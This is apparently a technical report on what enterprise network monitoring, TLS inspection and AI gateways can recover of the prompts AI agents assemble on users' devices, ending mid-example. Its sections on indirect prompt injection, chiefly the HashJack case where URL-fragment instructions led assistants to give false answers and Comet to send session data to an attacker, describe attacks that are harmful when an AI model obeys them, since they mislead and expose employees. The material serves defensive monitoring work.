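# What enterprise monitoring can see when an AI agent builds its prompt on the user's device

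## How does an AI agent build a prompt on the user's device?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. When a person asks for something, the model picks a tool, such as one that reads a page, opens a file or runs a command. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks again until it has an answer. Most agents in offices are browser assistants, which are AI features in a browser or browser extension that read pages and may act on them. Desktop agents do similar work on a person's files and applications, and coding agents read, write and run code.

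A language model works only from the input it receives on a given call. That whole input, called the assembled prompt, contains instructions, page content, files, tool results, history, and the user's request (the words the person typed or spoke). Software selects and combines these parts. When it does so on the user's own machine, before anything goes to a model, the process is called client-side context assembly.

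Companies monitor their computers at several points, most of them chosen before AI agents existed. Network monitoring inspects traffic leaving the device, but it can read encrypted web traffic only where the company uses TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic at the company's own proxy, reads it and encrypts it again. An AI gateway is a company-controlled server that requests to models pass through, so the company can log and filter them. Endpoint monitoring, usually done with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, records processes, files and connections on the device and raises alerts. In-browser monitoring runs inside the browser, alongside the pages and the assistants. How much of an assembled prompt any of these can recover depends on where the prompt was assembled and in what form it left the device.

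### From one line to a full prompt

OpenAI's coding agent Codex makes a convenient specimen, because its code is public and one of its engineers has described the assembly in order. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a one-line request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before that line goes anywhere, the Codex program on the user's machine builds a message with three main fields:

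- The instructions field holds general directions for the model, which Codex reads from a file on the device or takes from its own installation.
- The tools field describes every tool the model may call. These include tools that the user has added through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting outside tools to an agent.
- The input field is a list. It opens with a description of the sandbox: which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Next come optional instructions from the user's configuration file, then "user instructions" that Codex collects from several sources, then a note of the working directory and command shell. The person's own line comes last.

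Each item in the list has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Codex assigns the "user" role to the collected instructions, the note about the working directory, and the typed request. The "user" role in a raw message therefore doesn't prove that a person typed the text.

OpenAI's server puts the pieces of the prompt in their final order and adds its own system message, whose content the Codex program does not control. So even a perfect copy of what left the laptop would lack that system message, which the model received.

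The loop begins when the model returns a tool call to read the README. Codex runs the command, appends both the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list again, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex could refer the server to a stored copy of the conversation instead, but Bolin explains that OpenAI avoids this, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who have opted for zero data retention. Because Codex resends the whole list each time, the total volume sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. For a defender, this means that a task has a separate assembled prompt for each model call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

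### Reading the page

A browser assistant has to convert a web page into input a model can read. The most detailed public account of how one does this is sshh12 (2026), *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*. In it, a GitHub user examines the source code of Anthropic's browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, as it stood at the start of March 2026. The account describes separate tools for reading a page as text, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. A threat analysis by the security firm Zenity Labs, *Claude in Chrome*, lists the same methods.

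The text tool finds the parts of the page most likely to be an article and returns the longest one under the page's title and address. This works for a news story, but for a page with buttons and forms, the agent needs the accessibility tree, a structured outline of the kind that screen readers use. To build it, the extension walks through the DOM (the browser's internal model of the page), down to fifteen levels by default, and lists each element's role, name and a reference number that the model can later use to click on it. The extension also shrinks screenshots of the tab to save tokens, the units in which models process input.

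By default, the tree includes elements not visible on the screen, so the model may read text that the employee never sees. The tree also includes the contents of form fields. Bay Security's *Claude's Browser Extension* (2026) shows a sample of the tree for a revenue dashboard: a heading, a table row for each business segment, a button for generating a report, and a text box for filtering by region, with its current value, "EMEA". For screenshots, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* confirms that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation.

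Chrome's own assistant, Gemini, can draw on a similar range of formats. The Chromium source code defines fields for text passages from a page, a screenshot of the tab, a PDF version and a tree of the page's content. According to Dejan, a secondary source, Chrome also blanks password fields and drops content embedded from other sites before it produces the structured version.

### The address and the other tabs

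The Claude extension returns the text of a page along with the value of `window.location.href`, the page's full address. This address includes the URL fragment, the part after the # sign, which the browser does not send to the website. Text in a fragment can therefore reach the model even though the website never receives it, and an attack called HashJack exploits this.

The extension also puts a list of tabs, with their ID numbers, titles and addresses, in the opening instructions and adds a fresh copy to the tool results when the tabs change. The sources disagree about which tabs the list includes. Bay Security describes a list of all open tabs and gives an example that includes an internal dashboard, a Gmail inbox and a page titled "Salary Review Q4". In sshh12's reading of the code, the list covers only the tabs in the session's tab group, a coloured set that the extension manages. Anthropic's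 *Get started with Claude in Chrome* fits the narrower account, since it tells users to drag tabs into Claude's group if they want Claude to view them.

The narrower account is probably right, because the code and the vendor's documentation support it. The sample from Bay Security, which sells a product for controlling such extensions, is also consistent with this account if its three tabs shared a group. Even under the narrower account, the prompt can contain sensitive information, such as the title of a salary review in a tab the agent never opens.

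Google states that Gemini in Chrome uses the content of the current tab by default. Users can also share up to ten other recent tabs, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. Venkat reports in *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google* that a test version of Chrome now displays a notice that the contents and addresses of tabs shared in AI Mode, a related feature, go to Google.

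### Files, memory and tool results

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a desktop agent for office work that can read and write files in folders the user has connected. Its prompts can also include instructions that apply to every session, instructions for a particular folder, and memories from the user's earlier chats. Claude can update the folder instructions by itself during a session. So a line in the prompt that looks like company guidance may be something Claude wrote in an earlier session, perhaps after reading a document from outside the company.

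Most of the material that an agent fetches arrives as tool results. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that the model reads a web page or opens an email by calling a tool, which returns the content. Some tools make their own model calls. When the main model in the Claude extension needs to find an element such as a login button, one tool sends the full accessibility tree to a second model call, which returns at most twenty matching elements. The main conversation receives only those matches. An accurate log of that conversation would still omit the largest piece of page data that left the browser in that step.

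### Trimming to fit

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, so software has to shorten long conversations. The Claude extension caps each page read at 50,000 characters by default. If the result would be longer, the tool returns an error suggesting a narrower read. Once the conversation's messages reach about 25 megabytes, the extension also replaces older images with placeholders.

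Once a conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex asks OpenAI's server to compact it and continues from the shorter list that the server returns. That list includes an encrypted item which preserves, in Bolin's words, "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The Codex program can store this item and send it back, but can't read it. From then on, the device no longer holds a readable copy of everything the model is working from. Anyone who wants to know what the model was working from at a given step of a long task needs a record made at that step.

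### On the device, on the server, or both

When a vendor's server builds the prompt instead, the device sends a pointer or a short request and the server collects the material. Few products build prompts entirely on the device or entirely on the server. Gemini in Chrome takes page content from the tab, but for a Google Doc it may read the entire document directly from the user's Workspace account, including parts that the tab had not loaded. Material fetched this way enters the prompt without passing through the user's device.

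During 2026, Anthropic's products have moved towards running the agent's loop on its servers. In the version of the extension that sshh12 took apart, the loop ran inside the browser. The extension downloaded its basic instructions from Anthropic, added the local details, and called the model directly. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the side panel runs as a Cowork session on most paid plans. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that Cowork's loop now runs on Anthropic's servers by default. When the agent needs a local file or the browser, the servers send a request to the Claude desktop app on the user's computer and process the result. *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that users of the newest interface cannot choose to run tasks locally.

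The older arrangement remains mainly in large companies. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, the side panel keeps its "classic" form until an owner enables both the extension and Cowork in the cloud, and existing desktop deployments can still run Cowork's loop on the device. Sshh12's account presumably still describes the classic panel fairly well, though Anthropic may have changed details since March. Both arrangements have the same product name, so a security team has to find out which one its staff have.

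Two programs on the same laptop may communicate through a server. Bay Security intercepted the local channel between Chrome and Anthropic's other software and found only status messages. The browser commands and the returned page content went through Anthropic's cloud. But the code that sshh12 read supports tool requests over the local channel, so the route may depend on the version or setup.

Some models run entirely on the device. Voss's *The Browser That Brought Its Own AI* describes Gemini Nano, which Google supplies with Chrome. Chrome downloads the model in the background, without a dialog, once a page or extension calls for it. The computer must have more than 4 GB of video memory, 16 GB of main memory and 22 GB of free disk space. Extensions can use the model through seven programming interfaces, for tasks such as summarising, translating and free-form prompting, and the processing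 stays on the machine. An extension that summarised a contract this way would assemble a prompt and get an answer without sending either to a model provider. Companies can switch the model off by policy.

Coding agents allow something similar. Codex can be configured to send its requests to any server that implements the interface Codex uses, which in principle includes one on the same computer.

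### What nine browser assistants sent

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest measurement of how common each design is. The researchers installed popular AI assistant extensions for Chrome on a dedicated laptop, each in a fresh browser profile. They routed the traffic through a proxy whose certificate they had set Chrome to trust, so they could read the decrypted contents, much as a company does with TLS inspection. They visited twenty websites with each assistant. Ten were public, such as a news site and Wikipedia, and ten held private information, including a health portal, an email account and a bank. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise a page and then asked a follow-up question about it.

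Their first preprint covered ten extensions. The published version by Vekaria and colleagues covers nine, which UC Davis, in a news article also titled *Big Help or Big Brother?*, lists as Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA, TinaMind and Copilot. (The preprint's tenth was Wiseone.) The preprint gives the site-by-site detail:

- HARPA collected the full DOM on all twenty sites.
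- Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's refund page.
- TinaMind captured only the part of the page in view.
- Perplexity sent the page's address, and its server fetched the page itself. That server was not logged in as the user, so it could not see private pages.
- HARPA and Copilot kept the user's whole chat history in the browser's storage and sent all of it with every new question.

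The assistants' extraction also skipped some elements that the browser displays, so they gave wrong or incomplete details on Netflix, Tinder and the bank's site. A screen recording of the employee's session is therefore a poor substitute for the prompt. It can show text the model never received and lack text that it did, such as text from the invisible elements in Claude's accessibility tree.

All but one of the assistants generated their answers through the vendor's own server. The exception was ChatGPT for Google, which Vekaria and colleagues class as client-side because the extension sent the question from the browser directly to chatgpt.com, under the user's own account. Its model still ran on a server, and none of the assistants used a model on the laptop.

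The audit's proxy sat between the browser and the vendor, so for the other eight extensions it could not capture what the vendor's server added or removed before calling the model. The extensions were question-answering tools, and most used models that are now well out of date. The audit is good evidence that page data leaves the device in bulk and that designs differ widely, but it is weaker evidence about any particular product in late 2026.

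### Instructions that arrive with the content

An assembled prompt combines the employee's words with text from web pages, emails and files, and the model has to determine which instructions to follow. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser, and gives ordinary-looking emails and to-do lists with invisible text as examples. Zenity Labs adds images and social media posts, and points out that a website cannot distinguish the agent's actions from those of the logged-in user.

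Vendors have made such attacks much harder. Anthropic reports that attacks on its current configuration succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combine known effective techniques. The company warns that its tests may not cover new kinds of attack, and an agent that reads thousands of outside pages a day gives an attacker many chances. When an attack succeeds, the resulting click or file access can look just like one the employee wanted. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the assembled prompt and some record of its provenance, meaning where each part came from.

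### The invoice example

Suppose a supplier emails an employee in accounts payable a link to an invoice on the supplier's web portal. The link ends in a fragment, as many harmless links do, for instance to make the browser jump to a particular part of a page. The employee opens the link and types to an agent, "Compare the invoice on this page with purchases.xlsx in my Suppliers folder."

The agent in this example is a composite of the products above. It is a browser assistant with access to one connected folder. Its loop runs on the laptop, and its model runs on the vendor's server. The employee's webmail is open in another tab in the agent's tab group. The task takes four model calls. The first returns a request to read the page, the second a request to list the files in the folder, the third a request to open the spreadsheet, and the fourth the finished comparison. Each call includes everything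 in the calls before it.

| Part of the assembled prompt | What it holds | Where it comes from | First present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message and general instructions | The vendor's rules for the agent | Vendor's server and the installed software | Call 1 |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of the tools for reading pages, clicking, and listing and opening files | Installed software and any add-ons | Call 1 |
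| Standing instructions | The employee's preferred format, and notes attached to the Suppliers folder | Settings and the folder; the agent may have written some of the notes | Call 1 |
| Memory | Facts kept from earlier conversations, such as the employee's role | Vendor's account storage or the device | Call 1 |
| Environment | Operating system and the location of the connected folder | Device | Call 1 |
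| Tab list | Titles and addresses of the portal tab, fragment included, and the webmail tab | Browser | Call 1 |
| User's request | Twelve words | Employee | Call 1 |
| Model's earlier output | Its tool calls, and any reasoning carried forward, possibly encrypted | Model | Call 2 |
| Page content | Title, full address with the fragment, invoice lines and total, and any text hidden from view | Supplier's portal, through the browser | Call 2 |
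| Screenshot | Everything visible in the portal tab | Browser | Call 2 |
| Folder listing | Names of all the files in the Suppliers folder | Device | Call 3 |
| Spreadsheet | The rows of purchases.xlsx, including those about other suppliers | Device | Call 4 |

A longer task would add one more part, a summary or a set of placeholders in place of older items.

The request is 76 characters long. A single page read can return up to 50,000 characters under the Claude extension's default limit, more than 600 times as many. The supplier wrote the page, its title and the link with its fragment, and may also have provided some of the descriptions in the spreadsheet.

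## What can network monitoring see?

An agent that reads web pages produces two separate flows of data: website traffic between the browser and the sites it visits, and model traffic between the agent and the company that supplies its model. Whatever the device adds to the prompt travels in the model traffic. The website traffic contains only material that the prompt may draw on, such as the page the agent reads.

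### What a monitor records without decrypting

Before connecting to a site, a device normally looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It then opens a connection with TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. The opening message, the Client Hello, usually includes the server's name in readable form so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right certificate. TLS encrypts the page and everything the user sends to it. A monitor on the company's network can still record the DNS lookup, the server name, the numeric addresses at both ends, and the size, direction and time of every packet.

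For website traffic, this kind of record can show that a laptop connected to a supplier's portal at 10:04 and downloaded a megabyte, but not which page the employee opened. For model traffic, it might show that the laptop sent 80 kilobytes to a model provider a minute later and received a short reply.

Upload sizes give some indication of how an agent works. An agent like Codex resends the whole conversation with every model call, so a task with many steps appears as a series of growing uploads. But a person's long chat can produce the same pattern. The total upload size also overstates how much distinct data left the company. If an agent reads a 50,000-character page and sends it in eleven calls, that page alone adds 550,000 characters to the total before compression.

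Companies already search traffic logs for unapproved AI services. Their proxies and cloud access security brokers (tools that discover and control the use of cloud services) match each destination against a catalogue. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes one such product, Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, which lists more than 31,000 applications and has categories for generative AI, model providers and MCP servers. Defender can't discover an application missing from its catalogue.

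Canale and Soulis compiled their own catalogue for a detector that runs on Windows laptops, and it shows how many ways there are to reach a model. Only 50 of its 184 entries belong to model providers. Another 25 are for aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one interface, and seven are for relays, which offer a provider's interface under a different domain name. A connection to an aggregator doesn't reveal which model answered, and an uncatalogued relay looks like any other small website.

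Even a correct match identifies only the service. As Canale and Soulis point out, an unapproved script and an approved application look the same on the network if they call the same provider. Telling them apart requires endpoint tools that can link the connection to a process.

The Client Hello can help identify the software that opened a connection, because its details differ between software libraries. Security tools condense these details into a fingerprint, such as the commonly used JA4. But a browser assistant probably has the same fingerprint as the browser it runs in. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on identifying web agents, cites earlier work that used JA4 to detect malicious bots and notes that that work only separated bots from humans.

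### What TLS inspection adds

A browser trusts a website because a recognised authority has signed the site's certificate. For TLS inspection, a company adds its own authority to the list its computers trust. The company's proxy can then present a substitute certificate to the browser, decrypt the traffic, and open a second encrypted connection to the real site.

In website traffic, the proxy can read the full address up to the # sign, anything the employee submits, and the page as the server delivered it. That page may differ from what the agent reads, because many sites build their pages inside the browser from separate pieces of data. An agent that reads the browser's internal model of the page also gets text the employee has typed but not yet submitted.

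The proxy can read whatever the device sends to the vendor in model traffic. For an agent built like Codex, that includes every part of the prompt assembled on the device, at every call. Vekaria and colleagues used a proxy this way in their audit of browser assistants and recovered page text, form entries and chat histories being sent to the vendors. Of the network records a company could keep, decrypted model traffic comes closest to the assembled prompt.

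The proxy still can't read anything that the vendor's server adds, such as a system message or a page the server fetches itself. It also can't read the encrypted summary in a long Codex session, because it removes only the outer layer of encryption.

A company can decrypt traffic without storing its contents. An ordinary proxy log records the time, user, address requested and number of bytes for each request. For model traffic, the address is the vendor's API, which may be the same for every prompt. To keep the prompts, the company has to store the request bodies, which are large because the agent resends the entire context each time. An AI gateway can keep similar records without intercepting traffic, because the agent is configured to connect to it.

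Certificate pinning can prevent inspection. A program that uses pinning accepts only the certificates or keys its developer specified, so it rejects the proxy's substitute and the connection fails. The company then has to either block the service or exempt it from inspection, which leaves only sizes, times and names visible. Some programs don't pin but maintain their own list of trusted authorities, so they reject the proxy until an administrator adds the company's authority to that list. Browser extensions are usually easier to inspect because they rely on the browser's own certificate checks. A security team has to test each desktop or coding agent and retest it after major updates.

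### What weakens the view

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a published internet standard since March 2026, hides the server name. The browser encrypts the real name with a key that the site publishes through DNS, and the readable part of the message contains only a stand-in name, typically one that many sites share. Canale and Soulis point out that, according to the standard, ECH alone can't conceal which server a device is contacting from an observer who has the DNS lookup or the numeric address. A company that runs its own DNS servers can still log the name, unless the browser sends encrypted lookups to an outside service.

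Many model providers use shared content-delivery networks, which deliver many unrelated websites from the same addresses, so the numeric address is less useful. If ECH hides the name and the monitor cannot see the DNS lookup either, it may be unable to tell a model provider from a clothing shop on the same network. Some services are easier to recognise. Canale and Soulis note, for example, that Anthropic documents address ranges dedicated to its API, the interface that programs use to call its models.

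ECH and shared addresses mainly affect companies that monitor only server names and IP addresses. When an employee works from home or a hotel, the company's network equipment records none of the laptop's traffic unless software on the laptop sends it through the company's proxy or a cloud version of it. If the model runs on the laptop, the agent produces no model traffic, only website traffic for any pages it reads.

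### What researchers recover from encrypted model traffic

Encryption hides the content of model traffic but leaves its rhythm. Most assistants stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it. The encryption in common use adds a fixed amount to each piece of data:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant

Anyone who can record the packets can therefore estimate the length of each piece of the answer and measure the time between pieces. Researchers have used these lengths and timings to infer a growing variety of things.

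Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tried to recover the text itself. They turned packet sizes into a sequence of token lengths and trained language models to guess sentences that fit. Many different sentences can fit the same lengths. For example, there are roughly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ... and a ..." with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun.

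To narrow the choice, the researchers used one model to guess the opening sentence of an answer and another to guess each later sentence, with the previous guess as context. They also trained both models on sample answers from the target assistant, whose stock phrases made its wording easier to predict. Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Canale and Soulis give 27% and 53%, from the version that Weiss and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference later in 2024.

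Despite its title, the study recovered the assistant's answers, not the user's prompts. The assistant streams its answer in small pieces, but the user's device sends the prompt as one message, which reveals little beyond its total length. An observer can guess at the prompt from the answer, especially when the assistant repeats the question. Several vendors have since changed how they stream. Cloudflare began adding random padding to each token, and in a later abstract, Weiss and colleagues write that OpenAI and Microsoft had the leak "prior to our disclosure".

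In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried an easier task, detecting a single topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses, then tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

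The paper's main measure combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier finds). The text says that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but the table shows only about 13 at that level. The lowest score was 71.2%, for a small Amazon model.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations. This projection is fragile, as they partly acknowledge. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 ordinary questions per model, so "100%" means that none of those questions caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision to below 5%, even at 20% recall. A company that makes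 millions of model calls a month would need far stronger evidence before acting on such an alert.

All the Whisper Leak results predate the vendors' fixes. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't respond. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that this probably removed the practical risk from current techniques, but that better ones might bring it back.

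Agents' network traffic reveals more than chatbots' does, because searching the web, running code and generating an image each produce a different pattern of pauses and bursts. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built AgentPrint, a system that exploits these patterns. They chose 50 GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, and wrote prompts to trigger each one's special functions. AgentPrint divides each recording of the traffic into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction, and uses a neural network to classify the result.

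AgentPrint identified the correct agent with an F1 score of 0.866 and the correct behaviour type, out of five, with a score of 0.924. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) When the test also included agents from outside the list of 50, median scores stayed above 0.80. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time and that an observer could separate this traffic from other browsing. The GPTs also ran their tools on OpenAI's servers. An agent that opens files on a laptop would produce different traffic patterns, since it would upload the files' contents in the next model call, so the scores don't apply directly to such agents.

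A benchmark that covers both single models and teams of agents comes from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, which makes 60,000 exchanges, and also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. A standard classifier then tried to identify the model, the category of prompt and the team's task. The abstract gives higher figures than the body of the paper:

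| What the classifier identified | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the detailed results | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models answered | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six categories the prompt belonged to | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of agents performed | up to 90.7% | 86.0% | 10% |

The detailed results are safer to use, but even these come from favourable conditions. The classifier always chose from a closed list of possible answers. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the ten open models on their own server, without the padding and mixed load of a commercial service. When they reworded the prompts, accuracy at naming the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. When they trained the task classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another way, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

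Using only the length of the request, the classifier picked the right prompt category 51.7% of the time, because a request to summarise a text includes the text, while a logic puzzle is short. This would probably not work with a browser assistant, because the upload also contains a page, a list of tabs and perhaps a screenshot, which affect its size far more than what the person typed.

Researchers have begun to adapt this work for defenders. *ANT* (2026), a collection of network traffic for auditing agents' behaviour, tests five existing methods for classifying encrypted traffic and eight for recognising websites from traffic patterns. A tool that could reliably flag risky behaviour without decrypting traffic would be valuable where pinning blocks inspection.

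But a probable topic doesn't show what a prompt contained. A classifier might correctly report that a laptop used a document assistant to compare figures. The report would contain no file names, amounts or addresses, and it wouldn't show whether the agent opened the right spreadsheet, or whether the comparison came from the employee's request or from a sentence on a web page. The classifier also gives only a probability, and an investigator has no text to check it against. Canale and Soulis add that the method doesn't identify the process or the user, and that inferring topics comes close to the content that a governance tool should leave alone. A company that can lawfully decrypt the traffic has little reason to use this method.

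### HashJack and instructions in web addresses

What a company can see of a HashJack attack depends largely on which of the two flows it monitors. Simonovich (2025) described the technique in *HashJack* for the security firm Cato Networks on 25 November. An attacker adds instructions to the fragment of a link to a genuine website. An employee opens the link, and the site loads normally. When the employee asks the browser's assistant a question, the assistant includes the page's full address, with the fragment, in the prompt, and the model may follow the attacker's instructions.

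Simonovich tested three assistants in detail and tried the same prompts on two more:

| Assistant | Result in the tests | Vendor's position on 25 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | Affected; the assistant could also send data out by itself | Final fix on 18 November |
| Copilot for Edge (Microsoft) | Affected, through text and links | Fix reported on 27 October |
| Gemini for Chrome (Google) | Affected, through text and links | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" |
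| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | The attack didn't work | No fix needed for the tested prompts |
| Atlas (OpenAI) | The attack didn't work | No fix needed for the tested prompts |

In five of the six kinds of harm tested, the assistant gave the employee something false or dangerous: a fraudulent support number, made-up financial news, harmful technical instructions, a wrong medicine dose or a link to a fake login page. All three affected assistants could do this to some extent, but the employee still had to believe the answer and act on it. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches, which made a direct visit to the attacker's site less likely.

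The sixth harm, data theft, occurred only in Comet, the one agentic product of the three, meaning that it could take actions as well as answer questions. In the test, the employee only asked an ordinary question about a loan, but Comet also sent details from the employee's session, such as an account number and an email address, to an address the attacker controlled. It did this in the background.

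A false answer from Copilot or Gemini produces no unusual connection until someone clicks. But a company might catch Comet's request to the attacker's address because the destination is unfamiliar or, if it inspects the traffic, because the address contains customer data. Simonovich doesn't say whether the request left from the employee's computer. If Perplexity's servers made it instead, the company's network would have no record of it.

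The vendors judged the problem very differently. Perplexity's bug-reporting service first closed the report because it could not identify a security impact, but Perplexity later rated the flaw critical. Microsoft confirmed the problem within about three weeks and said it had also dealt with similar variants. A Chromium engineer reproduced the behaviour two days after Google received the report, but Google classed it as low severity and did not treat it as a vulnerability. Google's position has some logic, because an assistant can use a fragment to identify which part of a page the reader is looking at, but it can do this without obeying the fragment as an instruction.

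Infosecurity Magazine's *HashJack Indirect Prompt Injection Weaponizes Websites* reported the same status for the three affected products on the day of publication. The security company F5 later advised businesses to disable Gemini in Chrome because Google regarded the behaviour as intended. This evidence does not show how the products behave a year later. Google may have strengthened Gemini without changing its formal position, and the fixes from Microsoft and Perplexity may not cover every variant. A security team that needs to know should test the versions its staff use.

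Simonovich didn't explain why Claude and Atlas resisted, but Claude probably did receive the fragment. When sshh12 examined the extension's code in March 2026, its page-reading tool passed the full address, including the fragment, to the model. If the version in Cato's tests did the same, the model received the instructions and declined to follow them, and different wording might have produced a different result.

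### Do fragments really never leave the browser?

Simonovich writes that fragments "never leave the AI browser", and that network tools can't detect HashJack because packets contain no fragment data. But Simonovich also writes in the same article that AI browsers send the full address, including the fragment, to their assistants. Both statements can be true only if the assistant's model runs inside the browser. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the Chrome test, runs on Google's servers, and Vekaria and colleagues found that the Copilot and Perplexity extensions also generated their answers on servers.

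The claim is therefore true of website traffic but not of model traffic. The request to the website omits the fragment, so it won't appear in the site's logs or in any tool that inspects that request. When a cloud assistant receives the full address, the model traffic carries the fragment to the vendor. F5 similarly says that fragments leak whenever any software copies a full address into logs, telemetry, link previews or an AI assistant.

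An inspecting proxy could therefore probably read the fragment in the model traffic if the assistant sends the address in a form the proxy can decode, the assistant accepts the company's certificate, and the company inspects the request body. This is an inference, and neither Cato nor F5 reports testing it. A rule that checks only the address of each request would still miss the fragment, because the request is addressed to the vendor and the fragment is in the body.

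The fragment may also have crossed the network before the employee clicked the link. If the link arrived by email, the company's mail system may hold a copy of the complete link. If the employee found it on another website, an inspecting proxy could have read the complete link in that page's code. In either case, a tool would still have had to treat the fragment's text as suspicious.

A fragment alone is weak evidence of an attack, because many web applications use fragments to choose which screen to display. Recording fragments also carries a risk, because some sign-in systems put access tokens in them, and anyone who obtains one may be able to use the account. F5 recommends removing fragments before an address reaches a model and keeping them out of internal logs. Removing them from prompts is sensible for most tasks, but keeping them out of every log also removes evidence of an attack.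 A company may therefore prefer to store them briefly, with tight limits on access.

An attacker can put instructions in the fragment, the path or the query string (the part after a question mark) of a web address. Fragments are the hardest to monitor. Browsers send the path and query string to the website, unlike the fragment, so an inspecting proxy can read them in website traffic, and the site's own logs usually include them. Without inspection, all of these parts are hidden from the company's network.

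### The invoice example on the network

In the invoice example, the employee opens a supplier's link that ends in a fragment and asks an agent to compare the page with a spreadsheet. Suppose the laptop is in the office, the model provider has a recognisable server name, and the agent accepts the company's certificate. The network could then record the following:

| Event | Record without decryption | Additional record with TLS inspection |
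|---|---|---|
| Employee opens the link | DNS lookup and server name of the portal; time and volume | Address up to the # sign; the invoice page as delivered |
| Model call 1 | Server name of the model provider; upload size; a short reply | The 12-word request; tool definitions; titles and full addresses of both tabs, fragment included; the model's request to read the page |
| Model call 2 | A larger upload | The page text, including hidden text; the screenshot; the model's request to list the folder |
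| Model call 3 | A slightly larger upload | Names of all the files in the Suppliers folder; the model's request to open the spreadsheet |
| Model call 4 | A larger upload again, then a longer reply | Spreadsheet rows, including those about other suppliers; the finished comparison |

Listing the folder and opening the spreadsheet produce no network traffic of their own. Their results reach the network only because the agent includes them in the next call. Without decryption, an analyst sees only a change in upload size, which a second screenshot or a longer page could also have caused. From that record, the analyst could say that the employee visited the portal and that the laptop then exchanged data with a model provider four times.

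With inspection and stored request bodies, the analyst could read nearly everything the laptop contributed to the prompt. If the fragment contained instructions, they would appear in the first call's tab list and again in the second call's page result. The analyst would not see the vendor's system message or any memories that the vendor's server added.

Capturing the full prompt with an inspecting proxy also depends on the agent's loop running on the laptop. If the vendor moved the loop to its servers, as Anthropic has done by default for Cowork, the laptop would receive requests for the page and the spreadsheet and send back the results. The proxy could read those requests and results but not the assembled prompt, which would exist only on the vendor's servers.

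## What can an AI gateway see?

A company configures its agents to send their requests to an AI gateway instead of to the model provider, so the gateway doesn't have to intercept model traffic as an inspecting proxy does.

Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes the arrangement for Anthropic's coding agent. Each developer's copy of Claude Code sends its requests to the gateway with a credential the gateway issued. The gateway checks the credential, applies the company's rules on access and spending, and forwards the request to the provider with the company's own credential. The reply returns by the same route. A gateway can log the text, filter it or refuse to forward it.

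This requires setting the gateway's address and the credential on the developer's machine. Canale and Soulis note that most agents let the user change the address with a single environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start. An employee can therefore redirect an agent as easily as the company can. According to Anthropic's *LLM gateway*, administrators can prevent this in Claude Code by fixing the address in centrally managed settings, which makes Claude Code refuse any session pointed elsewhere, even at Anthropic itself.

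Some gateways don't keep prompts. Anthropic offers a gateway that companies run on their own infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway*, this gateway doesn't log or store the content of prompts or replies. By default it reports the developer's identity, the model, the number of tokens and the response time. A company that wants the text needs a gateway that stores complete requests.

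### What a complete request contains

A simple in-house agent might send a request like this one, much shortened, after its code has read an invoice page and a spreadsheet:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "messages": [
    {
      "role": "system",
      "content": "You help the accounts team check invoices."
    },
    {
      "role": "user",
      "content": "Compare this invoice with our records. Invoice 2291, 40 chairs, total 4,180.00. Please quote the order number. Order 7713, 38 chairs, agreed by phone."
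    }
  ]
}
```

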